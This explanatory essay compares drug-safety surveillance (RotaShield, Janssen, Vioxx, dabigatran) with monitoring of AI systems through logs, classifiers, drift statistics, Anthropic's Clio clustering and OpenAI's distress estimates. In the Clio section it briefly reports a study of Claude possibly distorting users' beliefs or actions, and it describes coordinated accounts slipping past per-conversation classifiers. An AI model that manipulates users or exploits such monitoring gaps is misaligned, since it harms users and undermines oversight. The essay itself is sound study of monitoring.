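The FDA licensed RotaShield, the first rotavirus vaccine sold in the United States, on 31 August 1998. In trials, 5 of 10,054 vaccinated infants and 1 of 4,633 unvaccinated infants had developed intussusception, a bowel obstruction. The difference could easily have been due to chance, but the package insert listed intussusception as a possible reaction. Government advisers also asked for surveillance, so doctors had some reason to suspect the vaccine when they saw a case.

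By 7 July 1999, VAERS had received 15 reports of intussusception in infants given the rotavirus vaccine, according to CDC's *Intussusception Among Recipients of Rotavirus Vaccine* (1999). Before the vaccine, New York hospitals had admitted about 51 infants per 100,000 with intussusception each year. Infants had received about 1.5 million doses, so at that rate about 15 would have developed intussusception within a week of a dose by coincidence. VAERS had received 12 reports of cases that began within a week, so the count alone was not alarming.

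The pattern of the reports was more suspicious than the count:

- Thirteen of the 15 infants had fallen ill after their first dose. Some imbalance was to be expected with a new vaccine, since many infants had not yet had a second.
- Their median age was 3 months. Intussusception normally occurs mostly between 4 and 10 months, so the average rate for all infants probably overstated how many coincidental cases to expect.
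- Twelve had their first symptoms between the third and seventh days after a dose, and none had them on the day of vaccination or the next day. This is unlike most VAERS reports. Morris cites a study in which 45 per cent of reported events happened on the day of vaccination and another 20 per cent on the following day. A mere tendency to report illnesses that start soon after a dose would not produce a gap followed by a cluster.

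In the previous eight years, VAERS had received only four reports of intussusception after any vaccine other than the rotavirus vaccine, according to CDC's *Suspension of Rotavirus Vaccine After Reports of Intussusception* (2004).

The reports prompted the CDC to ask for health-record data, which also suggested a higher risk but were inconclusive. Northern California Kaiser Permanente, a health plan that had vaccinated 9,802 infants, found 5.7 times the usual rate in the week after a dose, but the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 0.7 to 50. Investigators in Minnesota found five cases among vaccinated infants and a similar rate in the first week. On 16 July 1999 the CDC recommended postponing further doses.

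Two larger studies then confirmed the harm. One compared 429 infants who had intussusception with 1,763 who did not, and found a 37-fold increase in risk 3 to 7 days after a first dose. The other used the records of 463,277 children in managed-care plans and found a 30-fold increase. Both confidence intervals were wide, from roughly 10-fold to 100-fold. The vaccine caused about one extra case for every 5,000 to 11,000 infants vaccinated. Wyeth, the manufacturer, withdrew it on 15 October. A week later the CDC's vaccine advisers voted to stop recommending it, according to CDC's *Rotavirus Vaccine (RotaShield®) and Intussusception*.

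At that level of risk, Kaiser's 9,802 infants would have included only one or two extra cases. The health plan's records were better than VAERS reports in almost every way, but they covered too few infants to settle the question, while VAERS covered the whole country.

Publicity later brought in many more reports. By the end of 1999 VAERS had received 112 reports of cases that began before mid-August. Doctors probably reported most of them only after the suspension. Reviewers confirmed 95 of the 112 from medical records, so stimulated reporting added real cases here. If the 47 per cent reporting rate given earlier for this harm includes the late reports, VAERS had received a far smaller share of the cases when the CDC acted.

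### Smaller risks from the newer rotavirus vaccines

Two replacements, RotaTeq and Rotarix, reached the American market in 2006 and 2008. Regulators asked for trials large enough to rule out a risk like RotaShield's, and each trial enrolled more than 60,000 infants. Neither found an excess of intussusception. Monitoring after approval found one, but only after several years and some contradictory results.

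| American data | RotaTeq | Rotarix |
|---|---|---|
| VAERS, 2006–2007 | 160 reports, with no excess over 21 days but a cluster in the first week | Not yet on sale |
| VSD, 2006–2010 | 21 cases within a month, 20.9 expected | Not studied |
| VAERS, 2006–2012 | 0.74 extra cases per 100,000 infants after the first dose | 52 reports, clustered on days 4 to 7 |
| VSD, to 2013 | 8 cases within a week, 7.1 expected | 6 cases within a week, 0.72 expected, or 5.3 extra per 100,000 infants |
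| Mini-Sentinel, 2004–2011 | 1.5 extra cases per 100,000 infants after the first dose | No significant excess in the main analysis |

*Rotavirus vaccination and intussusception* (Yen, Healy and colleagues, 2016) brings together most of these studies. The VSD analysis to 2010 was too small to find the harm that later appeared. It covered 786,725 doses of RotaTeq, according to MDedge, and HealthDay reported that observed cases almost exactly matched the number expected. If two-fifths of the doses were first doses, about 315,000 infants received one. At Mini-Sentinel's estimate, the vaccine would have caused about five extra cases among them. A count that averages 21 often varies by four or five through chance, so the excess could easily have gone undetected.

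*Intussusception risk after rotavirus vaccination in U.S. infants* (2014) describes an analysis by Mini-Sentinel, the pilot version of the FDA's Sentinel System. The analysis covered 507,874 first doses of RotaTeq and compared the weeks just after vaccination with a later period in the same infants. The estimate was 1.5 extra cases of intussusception per 100,000 first doses, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.2 to 3.2.

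The longer VSD study, *Risk of intussusception after monovalent rotavirus vaccination* (2014), found a clear excess after Rotarix but none after 1.3 million doses of RotaTeq. The apparent disagreement with the result above mostly disappears when the doses are separated. After the first dose of RotaTeq, the VSD found 2.6 times the expected number of cases (interval 0.7 to 6.7), which is compatible with a real increase. Adding the second and third doses, which seem to carry little or no risk, diluted it. Mini-Sentinel had only 103,098 doses of Rotarix, so it had little chance of confirming the VSD's result for that vaccine. However, a secondary analysis that compared vaccinated and unvaccinated infants did find an increase after the second dose.

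VAERS reports gave an estimate surprisingly close to those from health records. Analysts compared the number of reports in different periods after vaccination, and their figure for intussusception after RotaTeq was about half of Mini-Sentinel's. Under-reporting could explain a gap of that size. However, paediatricians had by then been alert to intussusception for a decade, and the same method would do much worse for a harm that doctors did not expect.

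Both vaccines remained in use. Yen and colleagues cite an estimate that vaccinating the children born in the United States in one year would prevent about 53,000 hospital admissions for rotavirus by the age of five and cause 35 to 166 admissions for intussusception.

### Clots after the Janssen vaccine

The FDA authorised Janssen's COVID-19 vaccine on 27 February 2021, and US agencies paused it on 13 April because of the six VAERS reports mentioned earlier. All six patients were women aged 18 to 48 who fell ill 6 to 13 days after vaccination. Doctors were already alert to the combination of clots and low platelets because European regulators had just linked it to AstraZeneca's vaccine, which uses a similar technology.

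When the pause ended ten days later, investigators had found 15 cases among about 8 million doses. Laboratory evidence then made coincidence very unlikely. In a series of 12 patients with clots in the veins of the brain, 11 were tested for antibodies against platelet factor 4, a protein involved in clotting, and all 11 tested positive. By the end of August, VAERS had received 54 confirmed cases, or about 3.8 per million doses. In May 2022, the FDA restricted the vaccine to adults who could not or would not take a different one.

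The VSD would probably not have found this harm in April 2021, even though its analysts checked for problems every week. Its members are less than 5 per cent of Americans. If they had received 5 per cent of the 7 million doses, 350,000 of them would have been vaccinated. At the rate in the first six reports, the expected number of cases among them would have been 0.3, and the chance of no cases would have been about 74 per cent.

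RotaShield and the Janssen vaccine caused the kind of harm that spontaneous reporting detects best. The illnesses were rare enough for a doctor to doubt that the timing was a coincidence, and serious enough to bring the patient to hospital, where tests confirmed the diagnosis. They began within two weeks, while people still remembered the vaccination. *Interplay of Spontaneous Reporting and Longitudinal Healthcare Databases for Signal Management* (Crisafulli, Bate and colleagues, 2025) gives clotting after AstraZeneca's vaccine as an example of a harm for which reporting can be nearly complete in some countries. According to CDC, disorders that begin slowly or long after vaccination are much harder to evaluate than intussusception.

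### Heart attacks on rofecoxib

Rofecoxib, which Merck sold as Vioxx from May 1999, caused heart attacks, which are common and have many other causes. The VIGOR trial, published in 2000, found four to five times as many heart attacks among patients on rofecoxib as among those on naproxen, an older painkiller. Merck argued that naproxen had protected the heart. It withdrew rofecoxib on 30 September 2004, after the APPROVe trial found 1.50 heart attacks, strokes and similar events per 100 patient-years among patients on rofecoxib, compared with 0.78 among those on a placebo.

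Even after that result, a doctor could not have known what caused a particular patient's heart attack. The ratio of the two rates is 1.92, so by the earlier formula the chance that rofecoxib caused a particular event was about 48 per cent. Before the trials, most doctors would have put that chance much lower. An FDA-led study later estimated that the drug caused between 88,000 and 140,000 additional cases of serious heart disease in the United States. The estimate is rough because it applies the risks seen in trials to national prescriptions, but even a tenth of it would be a very large harm for a reporting system to miss.

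Health records could show the increase without anyone attributing a heart attack to the drug. *Early detection of adverse drug events within population-based health networks* (Brown, Kulldorff and colleagues, 2007) applied MaxSPRT, the sequential test described earlier, to old data from nine American health plans. It tested five drug–event pairs with a known link and two with none. MaxSPRT signalled four of the five known harms, after 13 to 39 months of surveillance, and neither of the pairs with no known link. It signalled heart attacks with rofecoxib after about 34 months. Counted from the drug's launch, that would have been early 2002, about two and a half years before the withdrawal.

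Surveillance might not have ended sales of rofecoxib in 2002. The investigators knew which harms to look for, and five harms are too few to give a reliable success rate. They also compared rofecoxib with naproxen, so Merck could have offered the same explanation that it gave for VIGOR. The FDA added VIGOR's heart-attack results to the label in April 2002, at about the time the test would have signalled, and the drug stayed on the market. A comparison with a drug other than naproxen would have been more useful. Graham and colleagues made one with Kaiser's records and presented it in August 2004. They found that rofecoxib users had 59 per cent higher odds of serious heart disease than users of celecoxib, a similar painkiller.

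With more patients, the alarm would have come sooner. A network ten times as large would have collected the same number of heart attacks in roughly a tenth of the time, if its members took the drug at the same rate, although late insurance claims would have offset some of the gain. A larger network mainly speeds up the detection of common harms, but for a harm as rare as the Janssen clots, the network's size may determine whether the records contain any cases at all.

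### Bleeding on dabigatran

Dabigatran went on sale in the United States in October 2010 as an alternative to warfarin, a blood thinner that doctors had used for more than fifty years. Both drugs can cause serious bleeding. According to the Institute for Safe Medication Practices, a non-profit group that monitors medication errors, the FDA received 3,781 domestic reports of serious events for dabigatran in 2011, including 542 deaths. It received 1,106 for warfarin, including 72 deaths, even though far more Americans were taking warfarin.

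Those counts are not rates, and reading them as rates would make dabigatran look many times more dangerous than warfarin. Doctors had little reason to report bleeding in patients on warfarin, which had been happening for decades. Dabigatran was new, had no antidote at the time, and was the subject of news stories and an FDA announcement about bleeding.

The FDA turned to Mini-Sentinel, which gave the opposite answer. Southworth and colleagues (2013), in *Dabigatran and Postmarketing Reports of Bleeding*, gave these rates for new users with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can lead to strokes:

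| Bleeding per 100,000 days at risk | Dabigatran | Warfarin |
|---|---|---|
| Stomach or bowel | 1.6 | 3.5 |
| Inside the skull | 0.8 | 2.4 |

This comparison had a serious weakness, because it did not adjust for differences between the patients. Doctors may have given dabigatran to younger and healthier people, who bleed less on any drug. Results from RE-LY, the trial of 18,113 patients that led to the drug's approval, already gave reason to suspect this. In that trial, the dose that most Americans later took caused more bleeding in the stomach and bowel than warfarin did (about 1.5 per cent of patients a year, compared with 1.0) but less bleeding inside the skull. Mini-Sentinel's first result matched the trial on bleeding inside the skull but contradicted it on bleeding in the stomach and bowel.

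Later studies of Medicare patients, which did adjust, matched the trial's results on both. Graham and colleagues (2015) studied 134,414 people aged 65 and over. Those on dabigatran had 28 per cent more major bleeding in the stomach and bowel than those on warfarin, but 66 per cent less bleeding inside the skull and 14 per cent fewer deaths. Hernandez and colleagues (2015), with a much smaller sample, found 85 per cent more bleeding in the stomach and bowel and a similar reduction inside the skull.

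Crisafulli and colleagues present dabigatran as a case in which reports raised a signal and Mini-Sentinel found no significant increase in bleeding. This is accurate but omits the Medicare results, which showed more bleeding of one kind in older patients. The reports still greatly exaggerated the danger. Mini-Sentinel's early analysis corrected that exaggeration by using a denominator, but it introduced an error of its own because it did not make a fair comparison.

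### A stroke alarm in the VSD

Active surveillance can also detect a possible harm that other data do not confirm. On 13 January 2023 the CDC and FDA announced that the VSD had found a possible link between Pfizer's bivalent COVID-19 booster and ischaemic stroke, the kind caused by a blocked artery, in people aged 65 and over. About 130 of roughly 550,000 recipients had a stroke in the first three weeks after the booster. The rate was nearly 50 per cent higher than among recipients in their fourth to sixth week after it.

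The VSD's analysts were following many outcomes, for two brands of vaccine and several age groups, so they could expect an occasional false alarm. A raised ratio is also ambiguous in this design, because it can result from unusually many strokes soon after vaccination or unusually few later.

The agencies said they had found no similar signal in Medicare data, the Veterans Affairs records, VAERS, Pfizer's own database or other countries. Strokes are common at that age, and a doctor would rarely blame one on a vaccine given two weeks earlier, so VAERS could easily have missed a real increase of 50 per cent, much as spontaneous reports missed the heart attacks among people taking rofecoxib. Medicare's records were far more informative than VAERS because they cover most older Americans.

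Lu and colleagues (2024) later published a full Medicare analysis of 5.4 million vaccinated people, 11,001 of whom had a stroke. They found no overall increase after either brand of booster. Among people who had received a high-dose or adjuvanted flu vaccine on the same day, strokes from blocked arteries were 20 per cent more common after the Pfizer booster, but only on days 22 to 42. The VSD's alarm concerned the first 21 days and used days 22 to 42 as the comparison, so this finding does not support it. Chance could explain the Medicare finding too, because the analysis covered several subgroups and periods.

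The agencies published the signal before they knew whether it was real, and they did not change their advice on the booster. Publication let other researchers test the signal quickly, but it also alarmed the public about a harm that probably did not exist, which is a drawback of any system that checks data often and reports early.

### Scoring the methods against known answers

Individual cases cannot show how often each method succeeds or fails, because they are remembered partly for a method's success or failure. To estimate those rates, researchers use reference sets, which are lists of drug–event pairs that experts have classified as real harms (positive) or as having no causal link (negative). The Observational Medical Outcomes Partnership, a public–private research project, compiled one of the best known. It has 165 positive and 234 negative pairs, covering heart attack, acute liver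 injury, acute kidney failure and bleeding in the upper digestive tract.

Harpaz and colleagues used this set in 2013 to test methods that the FDA applies to its drug reports. They judged the accuracy reasonable, but found that it varied from one harm to another and suggested that other data might be better for some. Methods that corrected for masking and for other medicines the patients took performed better. Crisafulli and colleagues cite results from EU-ADR, a European project that searched health records in several countries, which suggest that such records are most useful for common illnesses with many causes, such as heart attacks, hip fractures and bleeding in the upper gut.

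Combining the sources can reduce false alarms. In *Combining signals from spontaneous reports and electronic health records* (2013), Harpaz and colleagues searched more than 4 million FDA reports and the notes of 1.2 million hospital records, and kept only the drug–event pairs flagged in both. They tested these against more than 600 established or plausible reactions. Among the highest-ranked pairs, precision improved by between 31 per cent and almost threefold compared with reports alone, depending on the type of reaction and how strictly they defined a real one. They also found a previously unrecognised link between rasburicase, a drug used during cancer treatment, and inflammation of the pancreas, and a review of the cases supported this link.

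Requiring both sources to agree has a price, however. Suppose 20 of 1,000 drug–event pairs are real harms, and that reports and records each catch 60 per cent of the real ones and wrongly flag 20 per cent of the others. If their errors are unrelated:

| Rule for raising an alarm | Real harms caught, of 20 | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One source alone | 12 | 196 | 6% |
| Both sources must signal | 7 | 39 | 16% |
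| Either source may signal | 17 | 353 | 5% |

The stricter rule, which requires both sources to agree, removes four-fifths of the false alarms but misses 13 of the 20 harms. It would have missed the Janssen clots, since health records alone might have contained no cases in April 2021, and the harm from rofecoxib, since reports gave little warning of it. A rule that accepts either source would have caught both, but staff would have to investigate about 370 alarms to find 17 harms. Agreement between sources is therefore more useful for deciding which alarms to investigate first than for deciding which to ignore.

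Weaknesses in the reference sets make the published scores less certain. Many of the positive pairs come from drug labels, and many label warnings began with spontaneous reports, so testing spontaneous reports against those pairs is partly circular. Publicity after a warning also adds reports, which makes a known harm easier to detect than a new one. A fairer test uses only data from before anyone recognised the harm.

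Some of the partnership's negative pairs may also be wrong. Hauben and colleagues (2016) searched the medical literature and found evidence of a possible link for about 17 per cent of them. If those links are real, a method that correctly flagged them would have scored worse. The partnership also classified some pairs by whether a particular textbook mentioned them, so two drugs with similar case reports could end up on opposite lists. And a set with four outcomes provides little evidence about the strange, unforeseen harms for which reporting is most valuable.

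### What regulators act on

Spontaneous reports still prompt much of what regulators do. *Evaluation of FDA safety-related drug label changes in 2010* (Lester et al., 2013) found that they contributed to 52 per cent of the changes, while clinical trials contributed to 16 per cent. Mini-Sentinel had barely started at the time, so the figures show how much the FDA relied on reports, not how reports would compare with a mature active surveillance system. They also leave out harms that nobody found.

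Sentinel still contributed little to the follow-up of signals a few years later. Dhodapkar and colleagues (2022) examined 603 potential signals that the FDA had published from its drug reports between 2008 and 2019. The agency had resolved 413 of them by the end of 2021 and acted on 78 per cent of those, usually by changing the label. For the signals of 2014 and 2015, the researchers also looked for outside evidence. They found a relevant Sentinel study for only 4 of 76 resolved signals, and none of the four supported the FDA's action. Published research supported it for 17. The FDA may have had good reasons to act on the case reports alone, particularly when a warning had few drawbacks, but often nobody had measured the risk.

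Crisafulli and colleagues wrote their 2025 position statement for a group within the International Society of Pharmacovigilance. The 19 authors include staff of drug companies, the European regulator and Sentinel. They want regulators to keep using reports mainly to detect harms and health records mainly to confirm or refute them. They argue that searching records without a suspected harm produces too many spurious signals, and they state that regulators do not routinely do it for drugs. The FDA's recent use of TreeScan is a small exception. This division of work fits RotaShield well but rofecoxib badly, because a harm that nobody suspects goes unstudied if records are searched only after reports raise a suspicion. Crisafulli and colleagues themselves recommend more work on using records to find common harms.

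Reports can also improve the design of a health-record study. Several FAERS reports described inflamed blood vessels in the skin of people taking newer blood thinners. Sentinel's analysts knew from these reports that the median delay before onset was 11 days, which helps in choosing how long to follow patients. They compared three of the drugs and warfarin with one another and found no difference in risk. In a separate study of more than a million new users, women taking rivaroxaban, one of the newer drugs, needed surgery for severe uterine bleeding 19 to 34 per cent more often than women taking the alternatives. That result contributed to a label warning for the whole group of drugs.

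Health records can in turn improve spontaneous reports. Crisafulli and colleagues describe an electronic system that lets drug-safety staff question the treating doctor through the patient's record, which cut the time needed to complete a report by 96 per cent. Hospitals could also search their own records for similar cases as soon as a signal appears, instead of waiting for doctors to report them. Linking each report to the patient's medical record would go further, but this is generally impossible at present because reports rarely contain an identifier that matches the record, and privacy law limits the use of one where it exists.

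## Monitoring an AI system's inputs and outputs

A company that runs an AI system can search its log for harms without waiting for a user or a doctor to notice one. It can then divide the number of harms it finds by the number of conversations in the log to get a rate.

### From a log to a decision

Suppose a developer wants to find conversations in which its chatbot recommends a dangerous dose of a medicine. It stores the users' messages, the chatbot's answers and any actions the system took, such as ordering tablets from an online pharmacy. Software then scores each conversation. The simplest scorer is a rule, which might flag any answer that mentions more than 4 grams of paracetamol a day. The rule costs almost nothing to run, but it misses an answer that recommends "ten tablets" and flags one that warns against taking 5 grams. A classifier, a model trained on examples that people have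 labelled, can handle more varied wording. A large language model can compare the whole conversation with a written policy, and may detect that the user mentioned liver disease twenty messages earlier. It costs the most to run, so a developer may use it only on conversations that a cheaper scorer has flagged.

Human reviewers then read a sample. Suppose the software flags 2,000 of a million conversations, and reviewers read 200 of those and agree that 50 contain dangerous advice. The precision is 25 per cent, so about 500 of the flagged conversations contain dangerous advice. The reviewers must also read some unflagged conversations to learn what the software missed. If they read 10,000 of these and find one with dangerous advice, the best estimate is that the software missed about 100 in total, which gives a sensitivity of 83 per cent. Because this estimate rests on a single case, the number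 missed could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to about 560, and the sensitivity anywhere from 47 per cent to nearly 100.

The developer can use these estimates to decide whether to retrain the model, block similar answers or suspend an account. It can also program some of these measures to take effect during the conversation, whereas a drug regulator has no such power over tablets that patients have already taken home.

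### Drift in medical prediction systems

Hospitals use models to predict which patients will deteriorate, bleed or return after discharge. Embí (2024), in *Enabling Effectiveness, Safety, and Equity via Algorithmovigilance*, compares the monitoring of such algorithms with pharmacovigilance, the monitoring of drug safety. *Algorithmovigilance, Lessons From Pharmacovigilance* also looks for methods that hospitals could borrow from drug safety. Models differ from tablets, whose ingredients stay the same from year to year, because a model's accuracy depends on its surroundings. Feng, Phillips and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement*, warn that a model's performance can decay when those surroundings change, even after a hospital has introduced it successfully.

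Analysts can look for a change in the patients (input drift), a change in the model's predictions (output drift) or a fall in accuracy. For the first two, they often use the population stability index (PSI). The analyst sorts patients into groups and compares each group's current share of the total, a, with its earlier share, e:

PSI = Σ (a − e) × ln(a/e)

Suppose half of a hospital's patients were over 60 when it installed a model, and 70 per cent are now. The PSI is 0.2 × ln(0.7/0.5) + (−0.2) × ln(0.3/0.5), or about 0.17. By convention, a value above 0.1 deserves a closer look and one above 0.25 indicates a large change. The same formula measures output drift if the analyst groups patients by predicted risk instead of age.

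Drift can occur without harm. If the hospital has opened a clinic for older people, and the model is as accurate for them as for everyone else, the change in patients' ages does not affect anyone's care.

Harm can also occur without drift. Suppose another model recommends antibiotics for bladder infections, and over two years the local bacteria become resistant to the drug it usually recommends. The patients and the recommendations stay much the same, so monitoring the inputs and outputs would not reveal the problem. If the failure rate rises from 5 to 20 per cent, a hospital that treats 1,000 patients a month will have 200 failures a month instead of 50.

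To find that harm, the hospital has to compare the recommendations with what happened to the patients. It may know the outcome of a bladder infection within a week, but it may have to wait five years to check a model that predicts cancer over that period. Successful treatment also complicates the comparison. Suppose a model raises an alert for 100 patients, 60 of whom would have a cardiac arrest without extra care, and doctors prevent 40 of the arrests. Only 20 patients have one, so the model's precision appears to be 20 per cent when it was 60 per cent. If engineers retrained the model on those records, it might classify such patients as safe.

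A widely used model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, shows why a hospital needs to track patient outcomes as well as drift statistics. The records company Epic had supplied the model to hundreds of American hospitals. Andrew Wong and colleagues (2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, in 2,552 of which the patient developed sepsis. At the threshold they used, the model flagged 18 per cent of all stays but missed 67 per cent of those with sepsis. Only 12 per cent of the flagged stays involved sepsis. Monitoring for drift might not have revealed the problem, because the model could perform this badly while its inputs and outputs remained stable.

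In a second study, Wong's group counted the same model's alerts at 24 hospitals in the three weeks before and the three weeks after the first COVID-19 cases. The number of alerts rose by 43 per cent, although the hospitals had 35 per cent fewer patients. The share of patients with an alert each day rose from 9 to 21 per cent. The model's output had clearly drifted, but some of the additional alerts may have been correct, because the remaining patients were probably sicker on average and severe COVID-19 can itself lead to sepsis. The University of Michigan turned its alerts off in April 2020.

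### What the FDA has asked about monitoring

The FDA regulates many medical AI systems as devices. In January 2025 draft guidance, it said manufacturers should generally have a plan for monitoring a device's performance after sale, according to HealthExec's *FDA to hopeful marketers of AI-equipped medical devices*. MedTech Dive later reported that the agency was still reviewing comments on the draft.

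In the same year the FDA asked hospitals, companies and the public how they monitored devices already in use. FDA's *Request For Public Comment* (2025) observes that developers test many AI devices mainly on past data or fixed benchmarks, which are not designed to predict how a device will behave as conditions change. The agency asked six groups of questions:

- which measures of safety and performance people use, and over what period
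- which monitoring tools they have, and how they balance automated checks against expert review
- where their data come from, and how they deal with gaps
- what prompts a closer investigation, and how they respond when performance falls
- how users' habits affect a device over time
- what obstacles and incentives they have met, and how they protect patients' privacy

The FDA particularly wanted to hear about methods that hospitals already used on a large scale. It uses "data drift", "concept drift" and "model drift" to mean the same thing, but statisticians usually reserve "concept drift" for a change in the relationship between inputs and outcomes, such as the antibiotic resistance in the example above. The distinction matters because comparing inputs alone can't detect this kind of change.

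The replies included the American Hospital Association's *AHA Letter to FDA on AI enabled Medical Devices* (2025), sent on the closing date, 1 December, on behalf of nearly 5,000 hospitals and other organisations. In August 2026 the FDA released a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI, which writes text or produces images. The paper covers many of the same questions, though it is unclear how much the earlier replies shaped it.

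Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) lists three kinds of monitoring that the FDA is considering. A company could repeat its benchmark tests at intervals, have clinicians review samples of a device's output, or watch for drift and declining performance. Repeating a fixed benchmark may reveal that an outside supplier has changed the underlying language model without warning, but not that the patients have changed. Clinicians could notice either problem, though only in the small share of cases they have time to read.

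The FDA also asks whether it could sometimes accept more uncertainty about a device before sale in return for stronger monitoring afterwards. This is reasonable for harms that monitoring would catch quickly, because no test before sale can cover every question a patient might ask. It would be much riskier for a harm like the one in the antibiotic example, which can be detected only by linking the advice to the patients' outcomes. Before accepting more uncertainty, the FDA would need to know which harms the company's monitoring can detect.

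None of this is required yet. FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* says it is not even draft guidance, and it does not address whether the agency would need new legal powers. RAPS, a society of regulatory specialists, reports in *GenAI* that the paper has drawn more than 500 comments. The director of the FDA's digital health centre has said that the aim is formal guidance, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that AI is also among the agency's guidance priorities for the 2027 fiscal year.

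### Finding patterns in conversations with Clio

A sepsis model predicts one condition, and the hospital eventually learns whether the prediction was right. But people ask a general-purpose chatbot for almost anything, so its developer can't list every possible harm in advance. Anthropic built a system called Clio to find patterns in how people use its chatbot, Claude, without having staff read large numbers of private conversations.

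*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to group conversations by content. A language model first writes a short description of each conversation, such as its topic or the user's task. A second model converts each description into a list of numbers, so that descriptions with similar meanings have similar numbers. An algorithm called k-means then sorts the descriptions into clusters. It starts with a chosen number of centres, assigns each description to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats the last two steps until the clusters stop changing. A language model then gives each cluster a title and a summary, and arranges related clusters under broader headings that staff can browse. In the team's example, analysing 100,000 conversations cost $48.81, or about a twentieth of a cent each.

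Like tree-based scanning, which searches thousands of diagnoses, Clio does not require an analyst to choose one harm to look for. But tree-based scanning compares observed cases with expected ones. Clio has no equivalent test, so its clusters are leads for people to investigate.

To test Clio's accuracy, the team generated 19,476 artificial conversations with known topics. Clio put 94 per cent of them in the right broad category, compared with 5 per cent for random guessing. It may be less accurate on real conversations, which often move between topics. The test is also a poor measure of how well Clio detects rare harms, because a system could sort 94 per cent of conversations correctly and still miss every example of a harm that occurs once in 100,000.

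For research on general use, Clio has four privacy protections. The team tells the first model to leave private details out of its descriptions, and gives the same instruction to the model that summarises clusters. The system discards clusters that come from too few accounts or conversations, and another model removes any cluster whose summary still contains private information. A check of 5,000 conversations found no private information in the final clusters, but Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that they can't offer a mathematical guarantee. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) studies how private information could still be extracted from such summaries.

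Anthropic removes some of these protections when it uses Clio to enforce its rules. It keeps small clusters in the results and lets a few authorised employees trace them to individual accounts. Staff review suspicious clusters before they ban anyone. In one case, the clusters included many accounts asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but investigators concluded that someone was coordinating the accounts and removed them. A classifier that scored each conversation separately would probably have missed this. Anthropic also ran Clio after it released a version of Claude that could operate a computer, and before the 2024 American elections, when it expected that misuse might take forms it had not foreseen.

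Tamkin and colleagues also used Clio to look for errors in Anthropic's safety classifiers. They had a language model rate how concerning conversations were, from 1 to 5, and compared each cluster's average rating with the share of its conversations that the classifiers had flagged. The two measures broadly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71, but the disagreements revealed errors. The classifiers had wrongly flagged people asking for help with their CVs and Dungeons & Dragons players discussing how much damage a monster could do. The classifiers had also often missed translations of sexually explicit text, and had flagged only 31 per cent of the conversations in a cluster of unrestricted role-play on sensitive themes.

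That 31 per cent does not measure sensitivity, because some of the role-play may have been within the rules. The comparison also treats the language model's ratings as correct, so it cannot reveal a kind of harm that both the model and the classifiers miss.

Anthropic has since used similar methods to study particular risks. In June 2025 it estimated that 2.9 per cent of conversations with Claude involved emotional support, advice or companionship. Sharma and colleagues (2026) searched about 1.5 million conversations for signs that Claude might be distorting a user's beliefs, values or actions. They found severe examples in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, and users tended to rate the riskier conversations more favourably than others. People who are pleased with a conversation are unlikely to report it, so spontaneous reporting would detect this harm poorly.

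### OpenAI's estimates of distress among its users

In October 2025 OpenAI published estimates of how often users of its chatbot, ChatGPT, show signs of serious distress. It had worked with more than 170 clinicians, and had drawn up detailed guides to the signs of each problem and to how the chatbot should respond. It then looked for those signs in real conversations. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives these figures:

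| Signs in the conversation | Share of users active in a given week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05%, which also includes suicidal thoughts and implicit signs |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

OpenAI said that month that ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users, so 0.15 per cent is about 1.2 million people a week and 0.07 per cent is about 560,000. The categories overlap, so adding them would count some people twice.

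No system of voluntary reports could have produced these figures, since someone considering suicide is unlikely to file a report about it. But the estimates describe users' distress without showing that ChatGPT caused any of it. About one American adult in twenty has serious thoughts of suicide in a given year, according to the US government's annual household survey, so many of these users would have been in distress anyway.

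OpenAI cautions that these conversations are so rare that small differences in measurement can change the results substantially, and that later estimates may not be comparable because it keeps revising its methods. It also notes that experts disagree about which responses are desirable. Clinicians who judged particular answers agreed 71 to 77 per cent of the time.

OpenAI also reported that an update to its GPT-5 model had reduced undesirable answers in real conversations by about 65 per cent for suicide and self-harm and 80 per cent for emotional reliance. It did not give the rates, so a 65 per cent reduction could mean a fall from 10 per cent of relevant answers to 3.5 per cent, or from 1 per cent to 0.35 per cent. It did give absolute scores for its tests. On more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, the updated model gave acceptable answers 91 per cent of the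 time, compared with 77 per cent for the earlier version. But OpenAI had chosen those conversations because its models handled them badly, and its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* cautions that the error rates do not represent ordinary use.

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) builds on the October figures. It estimates that Americans had about 4 million conversations with chatbots about suicide or self-harm in 2024 and 12 million in 2025, and that the chatbot responded badly in 2.4 million of the 2024 conversations and 4 million of the 2025 ones. The number of bad responses therefore rose while their share of the conversations fell from 60 to 33 per cent, which shows why a denominator matters. However, the researchers' model gave only a 59 per cent probability that use was growing while the risk per conversation fell.

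Mengesha and colleagues assumed that OpenAI's 0.15 per cent applied to every chatbot in both years, so the tripling in conversations reflects only the growth in users. They also used the share of bad responses in OpenAI's tests, which were deliberately difficult, so both totals are probably far too high. Better data were hard to find, since Google had published no comparable figure for its chatbot Gemini by May 2026.

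### Why rare harms produce mostly false alarms

When harmful conversations are rare, nearly all the conversations that a very accurate classifier flags can be harmless. Suppose a developer scans 100 million conversations, of which 1 in 100,000 is harmful, with a classifier that catches 90 per cent of the harmful conversations and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the harmless ones. The classifier would flag 900 harmful conversations and about 100,000 harmless ones, so about 99 per cent of the flagged conversations would be harmless.

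| | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 900 | about 100,000 |
| Not flagged | 100 | about 99.9 million |
| Total | 1,000 | about 100 million |

About 1 alarm in 112 is correct, a precision of 0.9 per cent. If reviewers spent two minutes on each alarm, they would need about 3,400 hours to find the 900 harmful conversations. For half the alarms to be correct, the classifier would have to flag no more than about 9 in every million harmless conversations.

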